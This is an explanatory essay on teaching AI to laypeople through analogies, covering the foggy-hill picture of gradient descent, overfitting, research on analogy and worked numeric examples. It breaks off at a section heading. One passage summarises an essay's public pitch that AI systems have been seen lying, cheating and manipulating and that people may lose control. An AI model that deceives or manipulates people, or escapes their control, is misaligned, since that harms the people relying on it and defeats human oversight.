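# Explaining AI to laypeople with everyday analogies, and what the analogies leave out

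## What an analogy does in an explanation of AI

People who explain artificial intelligence (AI) to non-specialists often compare a technical process to an everyday situation. Teachers of other subjects have long used analogies too, comparing electric current to water in a pipe or the atom to a small solar system. An analogy lets listeners use what they already know to reason about something they have never seen. It can also lead them to conclusions that are true of the familiar situation but false of the technical process, and they usually can't tell when this happens.

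One such scene is a walk down a mountain in fog. The walker wants to reach the village at the bottom but can see neither the village nor the path. She can feel with her feet which way the ground falls, so she takes a small step that way, feels again, and takes another. Training an AI system goes much the same way. A computer measures how wrong the system's answers are, works out which small adjustment would make them less wrong, makes it, and repeats this a very large number of times. Plus' *Maths in a minute* (2021), a short article for lay readers from a mathematics magazine at the University of Cambridge, uses almost the same scene, including the mist and the village.

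### What the hill stands for

To judge an explanation by analogy, a reader has to know the thing being explained. An AI model is a computer program that uses arithmetic to turn an input into an output. The arithmetic contains adjustable numbers, called the model's parameters.

Suppose a takeaway restaurant estimates its delivery times with the rule "minutes = a × kilometres + b". This rule is a tiny model with two parameters, a and b. If a is 5 and b is 10, it predicts 20 minutes for a 2-kilometre trip and 30 minutes for a 4-kilometre trip. The restaurant's records show that those trips took 24 and 30 minutes, so the predictions were off by 4 minutes and 0 minutes, an average of 2. This average is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's outputs are on the training examples, here the two recorded trips. Changing a to 3 and b to 18 reduces the loss to zero, though the rule could still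 be wrong about the next trip. Training means changing the parameters to reduce the loss, and a computer does it without anyone picking the values by hand.

A neural network, the kind of model behind today's chatbots, is vastly larger and has a more complicated structure. It consists of layers of simple computing units with connections between them. Its parameters include the weight, or strength, of each connection, and a large language model has billions of parameters. It takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. Its loss is high when it gave a low probability to the piece that came next. Developers then usually train a chatbot further on other scores, such as people's ratings of its answers, but the parameters still change a little at a time in whatever direction improves the score.

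An analogy explains an unfamiliar thing, the *target*, through a familiar one, the *source*. In the fog story, the source is the hill and its walker, and the target is training. The *mapping* lists which part of the source stands for which part of the target.

| On the hill (source) | In training (target) |
|---|---|
| The spot where the walker stands | The current values of all the parameters |
| The height of that spot | The loss at those values |
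| The slope underfoot | The gradient: the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter |
| One step | One small change to all the parameters together |
| The fog | The computer works out slopes only at the current values and has no map of the rest |
| The village | Parameter values with a low loss |
| Grass, sheep, the walker's boots | Nothing |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) formally defines an analogy as a one-to-one mapping between items in the source and items in the target. The definition allows many items to have no match, so the last row can be empty.

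A *breakdown point* is more serious, because the source behaves differently from the target and reasoning from it gives a false conclusion. For example, a walker who always goes downhill may get stuck in a hollow halfway down, so a sensible listener will infer that training often gets stuck too. But a hillside has only the compass directions, while a neural network has a direction for every parameter. Plus explains that with that many directions, a spot that looks like a hollow in most of them almost certainly has at least one that still leads down. Unlike the grass, which nobody reasons from, the hollow misleads listeners because they have understood the analogy and are using it.

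The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still sorts these cases using terms that the economist John Maynard Keynes used in 1921. The known similarities are the positive analogy, and the known differences are the negative analogy. The neutral analogy is whatever is true of the source but may or may not have a counterpart in the target. Almost the whole hill is neutral to a layperson at first. She knows about hills but not about training, so the height, the hollow and the village all look equally usable to her, and only the explainer can sort them.

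### Metaphors, examples and simplified descriptions

Explainers mix analogies with other devices, and each goes wrong in its own way.

A metaphor describes one thing as if it were another, usually without stating which parts correspond. For example, "a neural network is an artificial brain" suggests something that learns, but does not specify what in the network corresponds to sleep or growing up. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) warn in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, that such a neurological metaphor might not be enough for someone accountable for a system's decisions.

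Metaphor and analogy overlap. In *Structure-Mapping*, the paper behind much later research on the subject, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983) holds that many metaphors, perhaps most, are analogies because they transfer a relation. Others compare only appearances, such as "The road is a silvery ribbon," an example from Gentner and Kurtz (2006).

An example is a member of the class under discussion. A spam filter trained on messages that users marked as junk is an example of a trained model, and no part of it stands for something else. An example misleads when the listener assumes the whole class shares its peculiarities, such as by concluding that every model sorts things into two categories.

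A simplified description stays with the target and leaves out detail, as in "training changes the numbers inside a model, a little at a time, so that its errors on the training examples shrink." It may omit something the listener needed, but it cannot bring in features of something else, such as hollows or a walker who wants to get home. An analogy can cause both problems, but it also lets the listener work out consequences that nobody has told her.

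Gentner treats these borders as matters of degree. The more surface features two things share as well as relations, the closer the comparison is to plain similarity, as when someone compares training one spam filter to training another. If the source loses its concrete objects and becomes a bare pattern ("a procedure that repeatedly reduces a quantity"), the comparison gradually becomes a general law.

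### Why the slope carries over and the grass does not

Gentner argues that an analogy depends on shared relations, and that adding other shared features does not improve it. This suggests how a listener knows to transfer the slope and ignore the grass. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to drive something else. The analogy would be no better if both also tended to be cylindrical. Similarly, "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4" is no better an analogy than "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400", although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200, because only the relation "twice as great as" matters.

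Her own theory, structure-mapping, therefore begins by separating two kinds of statement. An attribute concerns one object: LARGE(x). A relation concerns two or more: COLLIDE(x, y). There are also higher-order relations, which connect whole statements to each other, as in CAUSE[COLLIDE(x, y), STRIKE(y, z)]: x's collision with y causes y to strike z. A person interpreting an analogy then follows three rules:

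1. Discard the attributes of objects.
2. Try to preserve the relations between objects.
3. Among the relations, prefer those that belong to a connected system over those that stand alone.

The last rule, the systematicity principle, explains most of what people carry over from an analogy. When people hear that the atom is like the solar system, they infer that the nucleus is more massive than an electron, as the sun is more massive than a planet, but not that it is hotter. Both relations have the same form, but mass is connected to attraction, distance and orbit, so that changing one changes the others, and heat plays no part in that system.

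The hill analogy works the same way. GREEN(grass) is an attribute and drops out. HIGHER THAN(this spot, that spot) is a relation and carries over, because the loss is greater at some parameter values than at others, and a lower loss means the outputs are less wrong. Strictly, Gentner's theory requires the *same* relation on both sides, and what height and loss share is "greater than" on a scale. This relation belongs to a system, because the slope of the ground causes a small step in one direction to bring the walker lower, just as the slope of the loss determines which small change to the parameters makes the outputs less wrong. COLDER THAN(summit, valley) is also a relation, and true of a real mountain, but it drops out because it plays no part in how the walker finds her way.

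Experiments give this some support. In work that Gentner reports, people wrote down what they took comparisons such as "A cigarette is like a time bomb" to mean, and judges who did not know the theory classed each statement as an attribute or a relation. Relations outnumbered attributes in these interpretations, but not when the same people described the objects on their own. People also gave the highest aptness ratings to the comparisons for which they had written the most relational material. Gentner and Jeziorski (1993) add that adults judge an analogy more apt and more sound when the two sides share a systematic structure.

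In these findings, "sound" describes what people find convincing. A connected structure does not establish that the conclusion is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives counterexamples in both directions, including one that shows shared structure is not sufficient. "Has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent lines to do so.

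A better structural match does not always make for a better inference. Scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests by analogy that simple life might exist on Mars. Present-day Mars is freezing, so it matches Antarctica more systematically than the Mars of 3.5 billion years ago, which was probably warmer. But cold makes life less likely, so simple life is a likelier conclusion for ancient Mars, despite the looser match.

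Gentner's theory is compatible with all of this. Her rules produce candidate claims about the target, and she calls accepting them "a separate matter". Four decades later, in *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) lists the checks that remain: the mapping must be consistent, its inferences must not contradict what is known about the target, and they should bear on the reasoner's goal if there is one. A lay listener can check the mapping for consistency on her own, but she can't check its inferences against known facts about training, because she needed the analogy precisely for lack of those facts.

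### Teaching, convincing and prompting action

So far the hill has served only to show how training works, but speakers also use analogies for other purposes. *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* (Walliser, Zwirn and Zwirn, 2021) lists three functions: the didactic one gives a simple and evocative image of something complex, the heuristic one suggests a property to look for, and the argumentative one supports a belief in that property. The heuristic function matters mostly to researchers. For public explanation, the other two matter more, and so does getting people to do something, which is not on the list.

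A speaker can use the same analogy for all of these purposes. She first compares training to walking downhill in fog to teach how training lowers the loss. Then she says that the walker followed the slope without choosing where she would end up. In the same way, nobody at an AI company chooses in detail what a trained model will be like, so it may have tendencies its makers did not intend. Here she uses the analogy to make a conclusion feel plausible, though people disagree about how strongly analogies can support claims about AI risk. Finally, she makes the analogy part of an appeal for action by asking the audience to write to their representatives in favour of testing before release.

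Each purpose has its own measure of success. To test whether the hill analogy taught anything, one can ask a listener about something the speaker did not cover, such as what happens if the steps are far too long. She should say that the walker may step right over the valley floor, and that parameters can likewise overshoot. To test whether the analogy made the conclusion plausible, one can ask how likely she thought the conclusion was before and after hearing the analogy. One can also ask whether she thinks the conclusion is worth a serious look, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this sense of "plausible" from having some degree of probability. To test whether the analogy prompted action, one can count the letters listeners sent.

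None of these results can stand in for another. One listener may answer every question about slopes and steps and remain unconvinced about unintended tendencies. Another may be convinced because she pictured a careless walker who lost her way, but nothing in training corresponds to carelessness, so she was convinced by a point where the analogy breaks down. A third may write the letter because her friends are writing one. Appealing analogies have also misled people in the history of science. Gentner (1980), in *The Structure of Analogical Models in Science*, contrasts the helpful explanation of light by water waves with the misleading explanation of chemical processes by life processes such as putrefaction.

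Mueller and colleagues seem to take the opposite view. They write that explanation does aim at persuasion, but that persuasion comes only as a consequence of understanding how the AI works, what mistakes it can make and what safety measures surround it. This is more believable as a standard for explainers than as a description of listeners, who can be convinced without that understanding. A convinced listener is therefore not good evidence of a successful lesson. The woman who pictured the careless walker is convinced, but she may have no idea what a model's parameters are.

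## How to build an analogy and check it before use

The listener who pictured a careless walker took something from the hill that the speaker never meant to offer. An explainer can find many such inferences on paper, before speaking to anyone, by working in this order:

1. Write down the one claim the analogy has to carry.
2. Pick a source the audience knows.
3. Draw up the mapping as a table.
4. List the conclusions a listener could draw from the source, and mark the false ones.
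5. During the explanation, say aloud where the analogy breaks down.
6. Ask the listener to explain the idea back.

### The steps applied to one claim

The takeaway restaurant's adjusted rule fitted both recorded trips exactly. But a rule with two adjustable numbers can fit any two trips exactly, as long as the distances differ, so the fit is no evidence that the rule will work for a third trip. Larger models can also match their training examples closely and still do badly on new ones, which is called overfitting.

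For step one, the claim might be "Good results on the training examples do not show that a model will do well on new cases." It helps to write the claim as a whole sentence, because with only a topic, such as "overfitting," nobody can say when the analogy has covered enough.

A possible source is a pupil who prepares for an exam by memorising last year's answers. Most adults have sat exams and know that she would get full marks on the old paper but might fail the new one.

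| The pupil (source) | The model (target) |
|---|---|
| Last year's questions and answers | The training examples |
| Memorising the answers | Changing the parameters until the loss is low |
| Full marks on last year's paper | A low loss on the training examples |
| This year's paper | New cases |
| Poor marks this year | A high loss on new cases |
| Her wish to pass | Nothing |

For step four, the explainer imagines someone who knows all about exams and nothing about models, and writes down what that person might conclude.

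| Conclusion from the pupil | Is it true of a model? |
|---|---|
| To find out what she knows, set questions she has not seen. | Yes. Developers keep some examples out of training for this purpose. |
| She was lazy, or cheating. | No. Training lowers the loss, and there was no honest method that the model chose to avoid. |
| She either memorised the subject or understood it. | No. A model can memorise some examples and also pick up a pattern that holds for new ones. |
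| She will learn from this year's bad marks. | Not by itself. Unless the developers train the model again, its parameters stay the same however many cases it gets wrong. |

Three warnings are probably too many for a short conversation. The explainer should keep the one that matters most for what this listener will do next. A headteacher considering buying marking software needs to hear that the program won't improve from its own mistakes unless someone retrains it. Someone who worries that AI is deceitful needs to hear that an overfitted model isn't cheating.

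It is better to end by giving the listener a case than by asking "Does that make sense?", because people say yes. The explainer might describe a salesman who says his program got 99 percent of its training examples right, and ask the listener what she would want to know from him. The analogy has worked if she asks how the program did on examples it had never seen, but not if she asks why it cut corners.

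### Teaching-With-Analogies

Science teachers have had a similar routine for decades, called Teaching-With-Analogies, which the education researcher Shawn Glynn developed. CSUN's *Science Teaching Series* lists six steps: introduce the target, review the familiar concept, identify the relevant features of both, map the similarities, indicate the limitations, and draw conclusions. In an example from USC, the target is a cell and the familiar concept is a Lego. A routine is useful partly because people use analogies without planning to. Science and Children's *The Teaching-With-Analogies Model* (2007) points out that teachers who begin with "It's just like…" are often unaware that they are using one.

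Glynn's operations give the order of a lesson, while the first four steps above are preparation for one. A clear advantage of his version is that reviewing the familiar concept with the class shows whether they know it, and the electricity experiments described below suggest that this check is needed. But his step "indicate the limitations" doesn't include a way to find them, which the list of possible conclusions provides. Glynn also doesn't specify who draws the conclusions in his last operation. If the teacher does, she learns nothing about what the class took from the comparison.

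BOLD's *How can analogies promote learning?* gives teachers similar advice. It reports that Gray and Holyoak recommend pointing out irrelevant features and places where the analogy fails. It also suggests keeping both concepts visible at once, on the board or on a worksheet, as a mapping table does.

Following a routine does not catch every fault in an analogy. *Improving University Life Science Instruction with Analogies* examined teaching plans by 75 graduate teaching assistants who had learned to use a stepwise design tool between 2018 and 2021. Most used it systematically and found everyday sources for abstract concepts. Some of their analogies still put a heavy mental load on the learner, or gave non-human things human motives without addressing this. The analogy of the memorising pupil has the second fault, so an explainer who uses it has to address the implication that the model is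 cheating.

### Flowing water and moving crowds

The source chosen in step two affects which mistakes listeners make. The best-known evidence is *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds* (Gentner and Gentner, 1983), which examined whether people who describe electric current as a flow reason from water or only borrow the vocabulary.

People commonly picture electricity in one of two ways. In one, current is water in pipes, a battery is a raised tank or a pump, and a resistor (a component that impedes current) is a narrow stretch of pipe. In the other, current is a crowd moving along corridors and a resistor is a gate. Both pictures lead people to expect that more push gives more current and more resistance gives less. They lead to different expectations when a circuit has two batteries or two resistors, one after the other (in series) or side by side (in parallel).

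| Circuit | Current, compared with one battery and one resistor | Where the answer is easiest to see |
|---|---|---|
| Two batteries in series | Twice as much | Water: one tank on top of another doubles the height, and so the pressure |
| Two batteries in parallel | The same | Water: two tanks side by side stand no higher than one |
| Two resistors in series | Half as much | Either picture: everything must pass two obstacles |
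| Two resistors in parallel | Twice as much | Crowd: two gates side by side let twice as many people through |

Someone who pictures electric current as water tends to see two resistors as two obstacles, and so expects less current however they are connected. This is wrong for resistors in parallel.

In the first experiment, Gentner and Gentner recruited 36 high school and college students who knew little physics. The students judged the current in all four circuits and then reported how they had pictured it. The researchers analyzed only students who had used one picture throughout, and they excluded water users who answered questions about water incorrectly. That left seven water users and eight crowd users. As predicted, the water users did better on batteries than on resistors, and the crowd users did the reverse.

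This evidence is weak. The paper reports the difference in pattern as significant at the 5 percent level, but its test value of 4.53 is slightly below the usual cut-off of 4.67 for that many people. The students had also chosen their own pictures, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

In the second experiment, the researchers assigned each of 18 people an analogy, described on one page. Six read about water driven by a pump, five about water from a reservoir, and seven about a crowd of mice urged on by a loudspeaker. For two resistors in parallel, 93 percent of the crowd group's answers said the current would be at least as large as with one resistor, against 63 percent in the two water groups combined. This scoring was lenient because it accepted "the same" when the right answer is "more". On another task, where only "more" counted, the figures were 71 percent for the crowd,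 50 for the pump and 40 for the reservoir, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The prediction about batteries failed. The reservoir group should have found parallel batteries easy, but only 40 percent of its answers about their voltage were right, compared with 64 percent in the crowd group and 33 percent in the pump group. Gentner and Gentner then checked the answers about the water itself and found that the reservoir group had got only 35 percent of them right. Later interviews showed that many people think water leaves the tank strongly and weakens on its way through the pipes, which is the same false belief they hold about electric current.

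The experiments give modest support to the idea that different sources produce different errors. They also show how a familiar source can fail. Everyone has seen water run from a tap, but many people can't say what happens when two tanks stand side by side. An explainer should ask the audience a question or two about reservoirs before using one as a comparison.

### Using several analogies

In Gentner and Gentner's interviews, one person compared electric current to water and wrongly predicted less current through parallel resistors. The experimenter suggested thinking of a crowd instead. The person imagined two gates into an arena, saw that twice as many people could get through, and quickly corrected the answer.

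In 1989 Rand Spiro and colleagues argued for deliberately using several analogies for one concept, chosen so that each corrects something the others leave out or distort. They were concerned that in complex subjects, an analogy that helps a beginner can stay with her and cause misconceptions later. Using several analogies does more than warn the listener where one fails. For parallel resistors, where the water analogy is unreliable, she can reason from the crowd analogy instead.

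A writer could also pair the memorising pupil with a tailor who fits a jacket so tightly to a customer standing still that it splits when the customer reaches for a shelf. The worst false conclusion people can draw from the pupil is that the model is cheating, and the tailor analogy corrects this because a jacket can't cheat. But a tailor decides on every seam, whereas nobody picks a model's parameters one by one. The pupil is more accurate on this point because she took her answers from examples.

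Adding the jacket analogy takes time and attention. It needs its own mapping and its own list of false conclusions, and the listener has to remember which analogy answers which question, so it helps to tell her. Sirnoorkar, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Student and AI Generated Personalized Analogies in Introductory Physics*, collected explanations of how the energy of two atoms depends on the distance between them. In one AI-written explanation, the atoms pull like a stretched rubber band when they are too far apart and push like two magnets when they are too close. The magnets are needed because a slack rubber band doesn't push, and the explanation makes clear when each comparison applies.

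Gentner and Gentner suspected that one page was too short to get everyone to use even one new model. So in a two-minute explanation, a second analogy will often do more harm than good. It makes more sense in a course, or when listeners keep drawing the same wrong conclusion from the first analogy.

### How researchers score analogies

Researchers who compare large numbers of analogies, many written by language models, have tried to rate their quality. *ANVIL* (Noviello, Birillo and Migut, 2026) uses two criteria for analogies about computer science. *Target concept coverage* is how fully the analogy covers the properties in the target's definition, and *mapping strength* is how logically consistent the matches between source and target are. In the automated version, a language model lists the target's properties and grades each one from 1 to 4 on its coverage (from missing to comprehensively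 covered) and on its match in the source (from misleading to robust). The final score for each criterion is the average of its grades.

An explainer can do this scoring by hand. Suppose the definition of overfitting includes that developers can often reduce it by stopping training early. The pupil analogy leaves this out, so it scores 1 for coverage of that property. Adding the property would make the analogy worse, because a pupil who stops revising early usually does badly. But the claim from step one doesn't need this property, so the low score is no reason to drop the analogy. Coverage scores are more useful to a lecturer teaching a whole definition than to someone making one point.

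*Metaphoricity* is a different kind of criterion. *Metaphor Generation with Conceptual Mappings* (2021) used experts to rate, from 1 to 4, how well sentences evoked new and interesting metaphors, as "She destroyed his argument" evokes war. This is a reasonable aim for creative writing, but a flat sentence would get a 1 even if it taught perfectly well.

*Teaching Through Analogies* (Barakat and Kochmar, 2026) comes closer to what an explainer wants by rating *explanatory power*, or whether the analogy helps a learner understand the target, on a scale from 1 to 3. It uses the same scale for coherence (whether the pairing makes intuitive sense) and mapping soundness (whether the matches are structurally valid). *Long-Form Analogy Evaluation Challenge* (Bhavya, Palaguachi and colleagues, 2024) proposes seven criteria and separates factual accuracy about the source from factual accuracy about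 the target.

For *It Is Like Finding a Polar Bear in the Savannah!* (2022), He, Balayn and colleagues had 100 crowd workers write 600 analogies for the decisions of image classifiers. Five experts then rated a sample on nine dimensions, including familiarity, simplicity and helpfulness.

These schemes don't require raters to list the false conclusions a listener could draw. The "misleading" grade in *ANVIL* applies to the matches for the target's listed properties, and He and colleagues ask only whether a sentence has more than one interpretation. The analogy of the memorising pupil could get the highest rating on all of them and still leave people believing that the model cheated.

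Raters also disagree a lot. The usual measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Study | Raters | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 5 experts | Structural correspondence 0.15, helpfulness 0.14, familiarity 0.03, correct grammar 0.64 |
| Bhavya and colleagues | 2 researchers | Structural consistency 0.60, usefulness 0.62 |
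| *Metaphor Generation with Conceptual Mappings* | 3 experts | Metaphoricity 0.50 |
| Barakat and Kochmar | 7 graduate students | Coherence 0.38, mapping soundness 0.34, explanatory power 0.38, overall ranking 0.48 |
| Noviello and colleagues | 11 educators | Coverage and mapping strength, at most 0.15 |

One analogy in the study by He and colleagues compared the rarity of lemon in high-calorie food to the irrelevance of hair for recognising a human. The five experts rated its structural correspondence 4, 3, 5, 1 and 2, using every score on the scale.

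The low alpha for *ANVIL* may understate how much the raters agreed. Nearly all its analogies got 3s and 4s, so raters would often agree by chance, and alpha discounts that agreement. Noviello and colleagues therefore also merged the scale into two halves, acceptable and unacceptable, and measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to such lopsided scores. Agreement was then 0.77 for coverage and 0.71 for mapping strength. The educators mostly agreed that the analogies were adequate, but not on how good they were.

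One colleague's "I like it" is weak evidence that an analogy will work in a talk. In Barakat and Kochmar's data, people agreed with each other more when they ranked three analogies for the same concept than when they scored each one, so it is better to show several readers two or three versions and ask which helps most. Their preference still doesn't show that they learned anything.

### Analogies written by language models

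A chatbot can write those versions in seconds, and it will probably use analogies even if nobody asks for them. Sirnoorkar and colleagues had 839 physics students explain the energy curve of two atoms in language for second graders. Sixty percent of the students' own explanations contained no comparison. When the students gave the same task to AI systems, 96 percent of the answers used analogies, and 190 answers combined more than one. The study did not test whether any second grader understood the comparisons.

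Language models can write usable analogies. *ANVIL* is a system that generates analogies and animates them. One of its examples compares a common way of organising software to a restaurant: the part the user sees takes the order, a waiter passes it on, and the kitchen prepares the dish. The prompt requires a counterpart in the source for every property in the target's definition. Educators rated nine topics, and the median scores for most of them were 3 or 4 out of 4. An automated judge later found 88 percent of 50 analogies acceptable for coverage and 92 percent for mapping strength. The researchers had checked that judge against the educators' ratings of only those nine analogies, plus three deliberately bad ones.

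Barakat and Kochmar got less favorable results when they tested 12 models released in 2024 and 2025, using another language model to score the output. Each model's first suggestions averaged 2.46 out of 3 for coherence, but only 1.84 for mapping soundness and 1.90 for explanatory power across the models. The analogies sounded right more often than they fitted. Newer models may do better, and the automated scores agreed least with people's on mapping soundness. Still, a mapping table can expose a poor fit that a reader will miss when skimming.

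People make the same mistake without using a chatbot. One of the physics students compared the energy curve to the plot of a story and matched the climax to the energy peak. But the most important point on the curve is the lowest one, where the atoms are most stable.

### When plain language is better

Sometimes the explainer needs no analogy. *KISS AI Safety*, a short online essay, argues that people who talk to the public about AI safety should drop terms such as "mesa-optimization" and use a few plain sentences. Its pitch is that companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to build machines smarter than people, that nobody understands how these machines work, and that the evidence so far shows them lying, cheating and manipulating. According to the pitch, people will lose control of their future or die if that stays true. The essay says this pitch works even on non-technical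 people, but gives no figures.

Making a text simpler and shorter can remove the information that made it worth saying. "The AI did well in practice but badly in real life" uses only easy words, but a listener can't do anything with it. A longer version is more useful: "The makers adjusted the program until it got the old cases right. That doesn't show it will get new ones right, so it's worth asking how it did on cases it had never seen."

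The pitch in *KISS AI Safety* has this weakness in places. Engineers can write out every calculation a model performs, but they mostly can't explain why billions of parameters together produce a particular answer. "Nobody understands how these machines work" leaves out this distinction, and a listener who knows a programmer may think the speaker is exaggerating. The pitch also doesn't explain why machines that lie would end up in control.

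The essay says the public already knows the idea of a creation that escapes its makers, from the Bible and *The Terminator*, and that speakers should use it. So the plain pitch still relies on an analogy. The essay also includes a breakdown point, since it suggests telling people that there wouldn't be robot skeletons. It is right that a lay audience rarely needs jargon. But the claim written down in step one is a better guide to what to cut than the number of sentences.

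An analogy can also follow a literal explanation. According to the essay, its readers probably couldn't explain the greenhouse effect in four sentences, but a reply to it does. The reply's first three sentences are literal: carbon dioxide lets visible light through but blocks infrared, energy arrives mostly as visible light and leaves mostly as infrared, and so the temperature rises until as much energy gets out as comes in. The fourth compares this to running a tap into a sink with a partly blocked drain. The sink makes the final balance easy to picture, but someone who heard only that comparison would miss why carbon dioxide matters, because nothing in the sink corresponds to the difference between visible light and infrared.

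Literal language without an analogy is better for some purposes. The restaurant owner already knows about trips and delivery times, so he can understand "we checked the rule on the same two trips we used to make it" without hearing about a pupil. If people would first have to be taught the source, as many in the electricity experiment would have with reservoirs, the explainer might as well use that time to teach the target. Literal language is also better when a decision depends on an amount. A hospital choosing a diagnostic program needs to know how often it was wrong about patients whose records weren't used in training, and a story about exams can't supply that number.

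## Explaining gradient descent as a search on a hill

The quantities in gradient descent fit easily into the story of the foggy hill. Position stands for the parameters, height for the loss and slope for the gradient. *Gradient Descent*, an explainer from the online-education company DeepLearning.AI, tells the story with a hiker who is out after dusk with a dead phone. It also uses the hiker's stride to stand for the learning rate, which sets how large each change to the parameters is.

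The whole method fits in one line, which a computer applies over and over:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

The minus sign is there because the gradient points uphill. The loss falls fastest in the opposite direction, and *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026) points out that this is true for any number of parameters.

### A walk in numbers

Suppose a model has only two parameters, x and y, where x is how far east the walker stands and y is how far north. The height at each spot is x² + 4y², so the lowest point is (0, 0), where the height is 0. The walker starts at (4, 1), where the height is 16 + 4 = 20.

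For this formula, calculus gives a slope of 2x going east and 8y going north. At (4, 1) both slopes are 8, so the gradient is the list (8, 8). With a learning rate of 0.1, the rule subtracts 0.8 from each parameter, moving the walker to (3.2, 0.2), at height 10.4. The gradient there is (6.4, 1.6), so the next step leads to (2.56, 0.04), at height 6.56.

The table compares this walk with one that uses a learning rate of 0.3.

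| Steps taken | Position at rate 0.1 | Height | Position at rate 0.3 | Height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 1) | 20 | (4, 1) | 20 |
| 1 | (3.2, 0.2) | 10.4 | (1.6, −1.4) | 10.4 |
| 2 | (2.56, 0.04) | 6.56 | (0.64, 1.96) | 15.8 |
| 3 | (2.05, 0.01) | 4.19 | (0.26, −2.74) | 30.2 |

After one step both walkers are at height 10.4, but the walker with the longer stride has crossed the valley floor, from 1 unit north of it to 1.4 units south. Two steps later she is higher than where she started. Anyone who checked only the first step would think the two rates were equally good.

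The hiker began every step in the steepest downhill direction, but her measurement of the slope was accurate only where she took it, and she walked so far in that direction that the ground began to rise again.

On this hill, we can calculate how long a stride is too long. Each step multiplies x by (1 − 2 × learning rate) and y by (1 − 8 × learning rate). At a rate of 0.3, the multiplier for y is −1.4, so she lands on the opposite side of the valley floor each time, 1.4 times as far away. At any rate above 0.25, she overshoots and lands farther away with each step. A rate of 0.3 would work for x alone, but both parameters share one learning rate, so the steeper direction sets the limit.

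Very short strides are safe but slow. *Gradient Descent, Stochastic Optimization, and Other Tales* (2022) states that with a small step size the loss improves at every step, and *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) says that too small a step makes progress slow. Here, a walker with a learning rate of 0.1 gets below height 1 in 7 steps, while one with a rate of 0.01 needs 69. For a real model, nobody can work out the best rate from a simple formula like this one, which is one reason *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* calls using the method partly an art.

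The example also shows that the learning rate doesn't quite match the walker's stride. At a rate of 0.1, her first step is 1.13 units long and her second is 0.66, although the learning rate hasn't changed. The rule multiplies the learning rate by the slope, so steps are long on steep ground and short on gentle ground, the opposite of how a sensible hiker walks. Few lay listeners will need this correction unless they ask why training slows down near the bottom of a valley.

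### Balls, rivers, knobs and detectors

Explainers have replaced the walker with many other things. The replacements differ mainly in what information is available at each spot.

| Picture | What is available at each spot | A false conclusion it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Walker in fog | The slope underfoot | The model wants to get to the bottom |
| Rolling ball | A push downhill, on top of the speed the ball already has | Training always builds up speed |
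| River | A push downhill | A step can't be too long |
| Knobs and a display | One number for the current setting | The computer turns knobs at random to see what happens |
| Metal detector or Geiger counter | One number for the current spot | The same |

*Bumpy Terrain* (2018), a blog post about optimization, compares gradient descent to a ball rolling down a hill. But a rolling ball keeps its speed, while gradient descent in its basic form has no speed to keep. The walker's next step from (3.2, 0.2) depends only on the slope there, not on how the walker reached that point. A ball also rolls through the bottom of a valley and up the other side, so a listener may correctly predict that gradient descent can overshoot but blame speed rather than the learning rate.

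The ball better fits a common variant called momentum, in which each step also repeats part of the previous one. *Gradient Descent* explains that this can carry the hiker over small rises and dips. On the example hill, with a rate of 0.1, repeating half of the previous step makes the second step end at height 5.18 instead of 6.56. Anyone who uses the ball as an analogy should know whether they are describing momentum or plain gradient descent.

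*Practical Topics in Optimization* (2025) compares gradient descent to a river that runs from a mountain peak to the lowest point at its base. Water follows the ground closely, so the river resembles gradient descent with extremely small steps. The analogy can't show what goes wrong when the steps are too large, because a river has no steps.

Knobs have an advantage over all of these because each knob stands for one parameter, and listeners can imagine a machine with thousands of knobs much more easily than a hill with thousands of directions. However, they also know that people use knobs by turning one and seeing what happens. *Intuitive explanation of gradient descent* (2021) describes someone adjusting the heating in a Paris flat, who turns the knob in a random direction and keeps going if the temperature gets closer to what he wants. The post calls this "essentially the gradient part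 of gradient descent". That is nearly right for one knob, because comparing two temperatures shows which way to turn it. But if he turned a thousand knobs at random and read one thermometer, he couldn't tell which of them had helped.

*How AI Stops Guessing* (Onepagecode, 2026) illustrates this limitation with an imaginary console that has six knobs and an Evaluate button. Pressing the button prints a single number, the total error for the current setting. A user can tell from it how bad the setting is, but not which knob to turn or which way.

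A metal detector has the same limitation. Suppose someone is looking for a coin on a beach with a detector that beeps louder as it gets closer. She wants the loudest spot rather than the lowest one, which only reverses the direction of the search. If she stands still, she can hear how loud the beep is but can't tell which way it gets louder, so she has to move the detector and compare. Manning's *Introduction to neural learning*, a textbook chapter, has one heading for this kind of search, which it calls "hot and cold learning", like the children's game, and another for calculating direction and amount from the error.

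*Teaching Gradient Descent Through Analogies, Step by Step*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology (Koppelaar, 2025), develops an analogy closely related to the metal detector. A person with a Geiger counter looks for the place with the least radiation in a radioactive zone. The radiation level stands for the loss. She walks towards lower radiation for a fixed time, takes a new measurement and decides where to go next.

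The analogy could work well, but its mapping has two mistakes. Koppelaar's table matches the spots in the zone to datapoints (the training examples), but they should stand for parameter values. A listener who follows the table will think that training moves from one example to the next, looking for a good one. The analogy also describes the gradient as "a single reading for our current location", but the gradient is a list of slopes, as Koppelaar defines it next to the analogy, and a single reading would be the loss.

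Both mistakes are easy to fix. Each source of radiation can stand for a training example, because a counter adds up the radiation from all the sources, just as the loss combines the errors on all the examples. Walking changes the total reading, and the gradient is how quickly it changes in each direction. The reviewers in the thesis, mostly students who had passed a course in machine learning, saw the mapping tables. Seven of them rated the analogy that contained the datapoint mistake, and it had the highest average of the six analogies, 2.67 out of 3.

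### What it costs to find a slope

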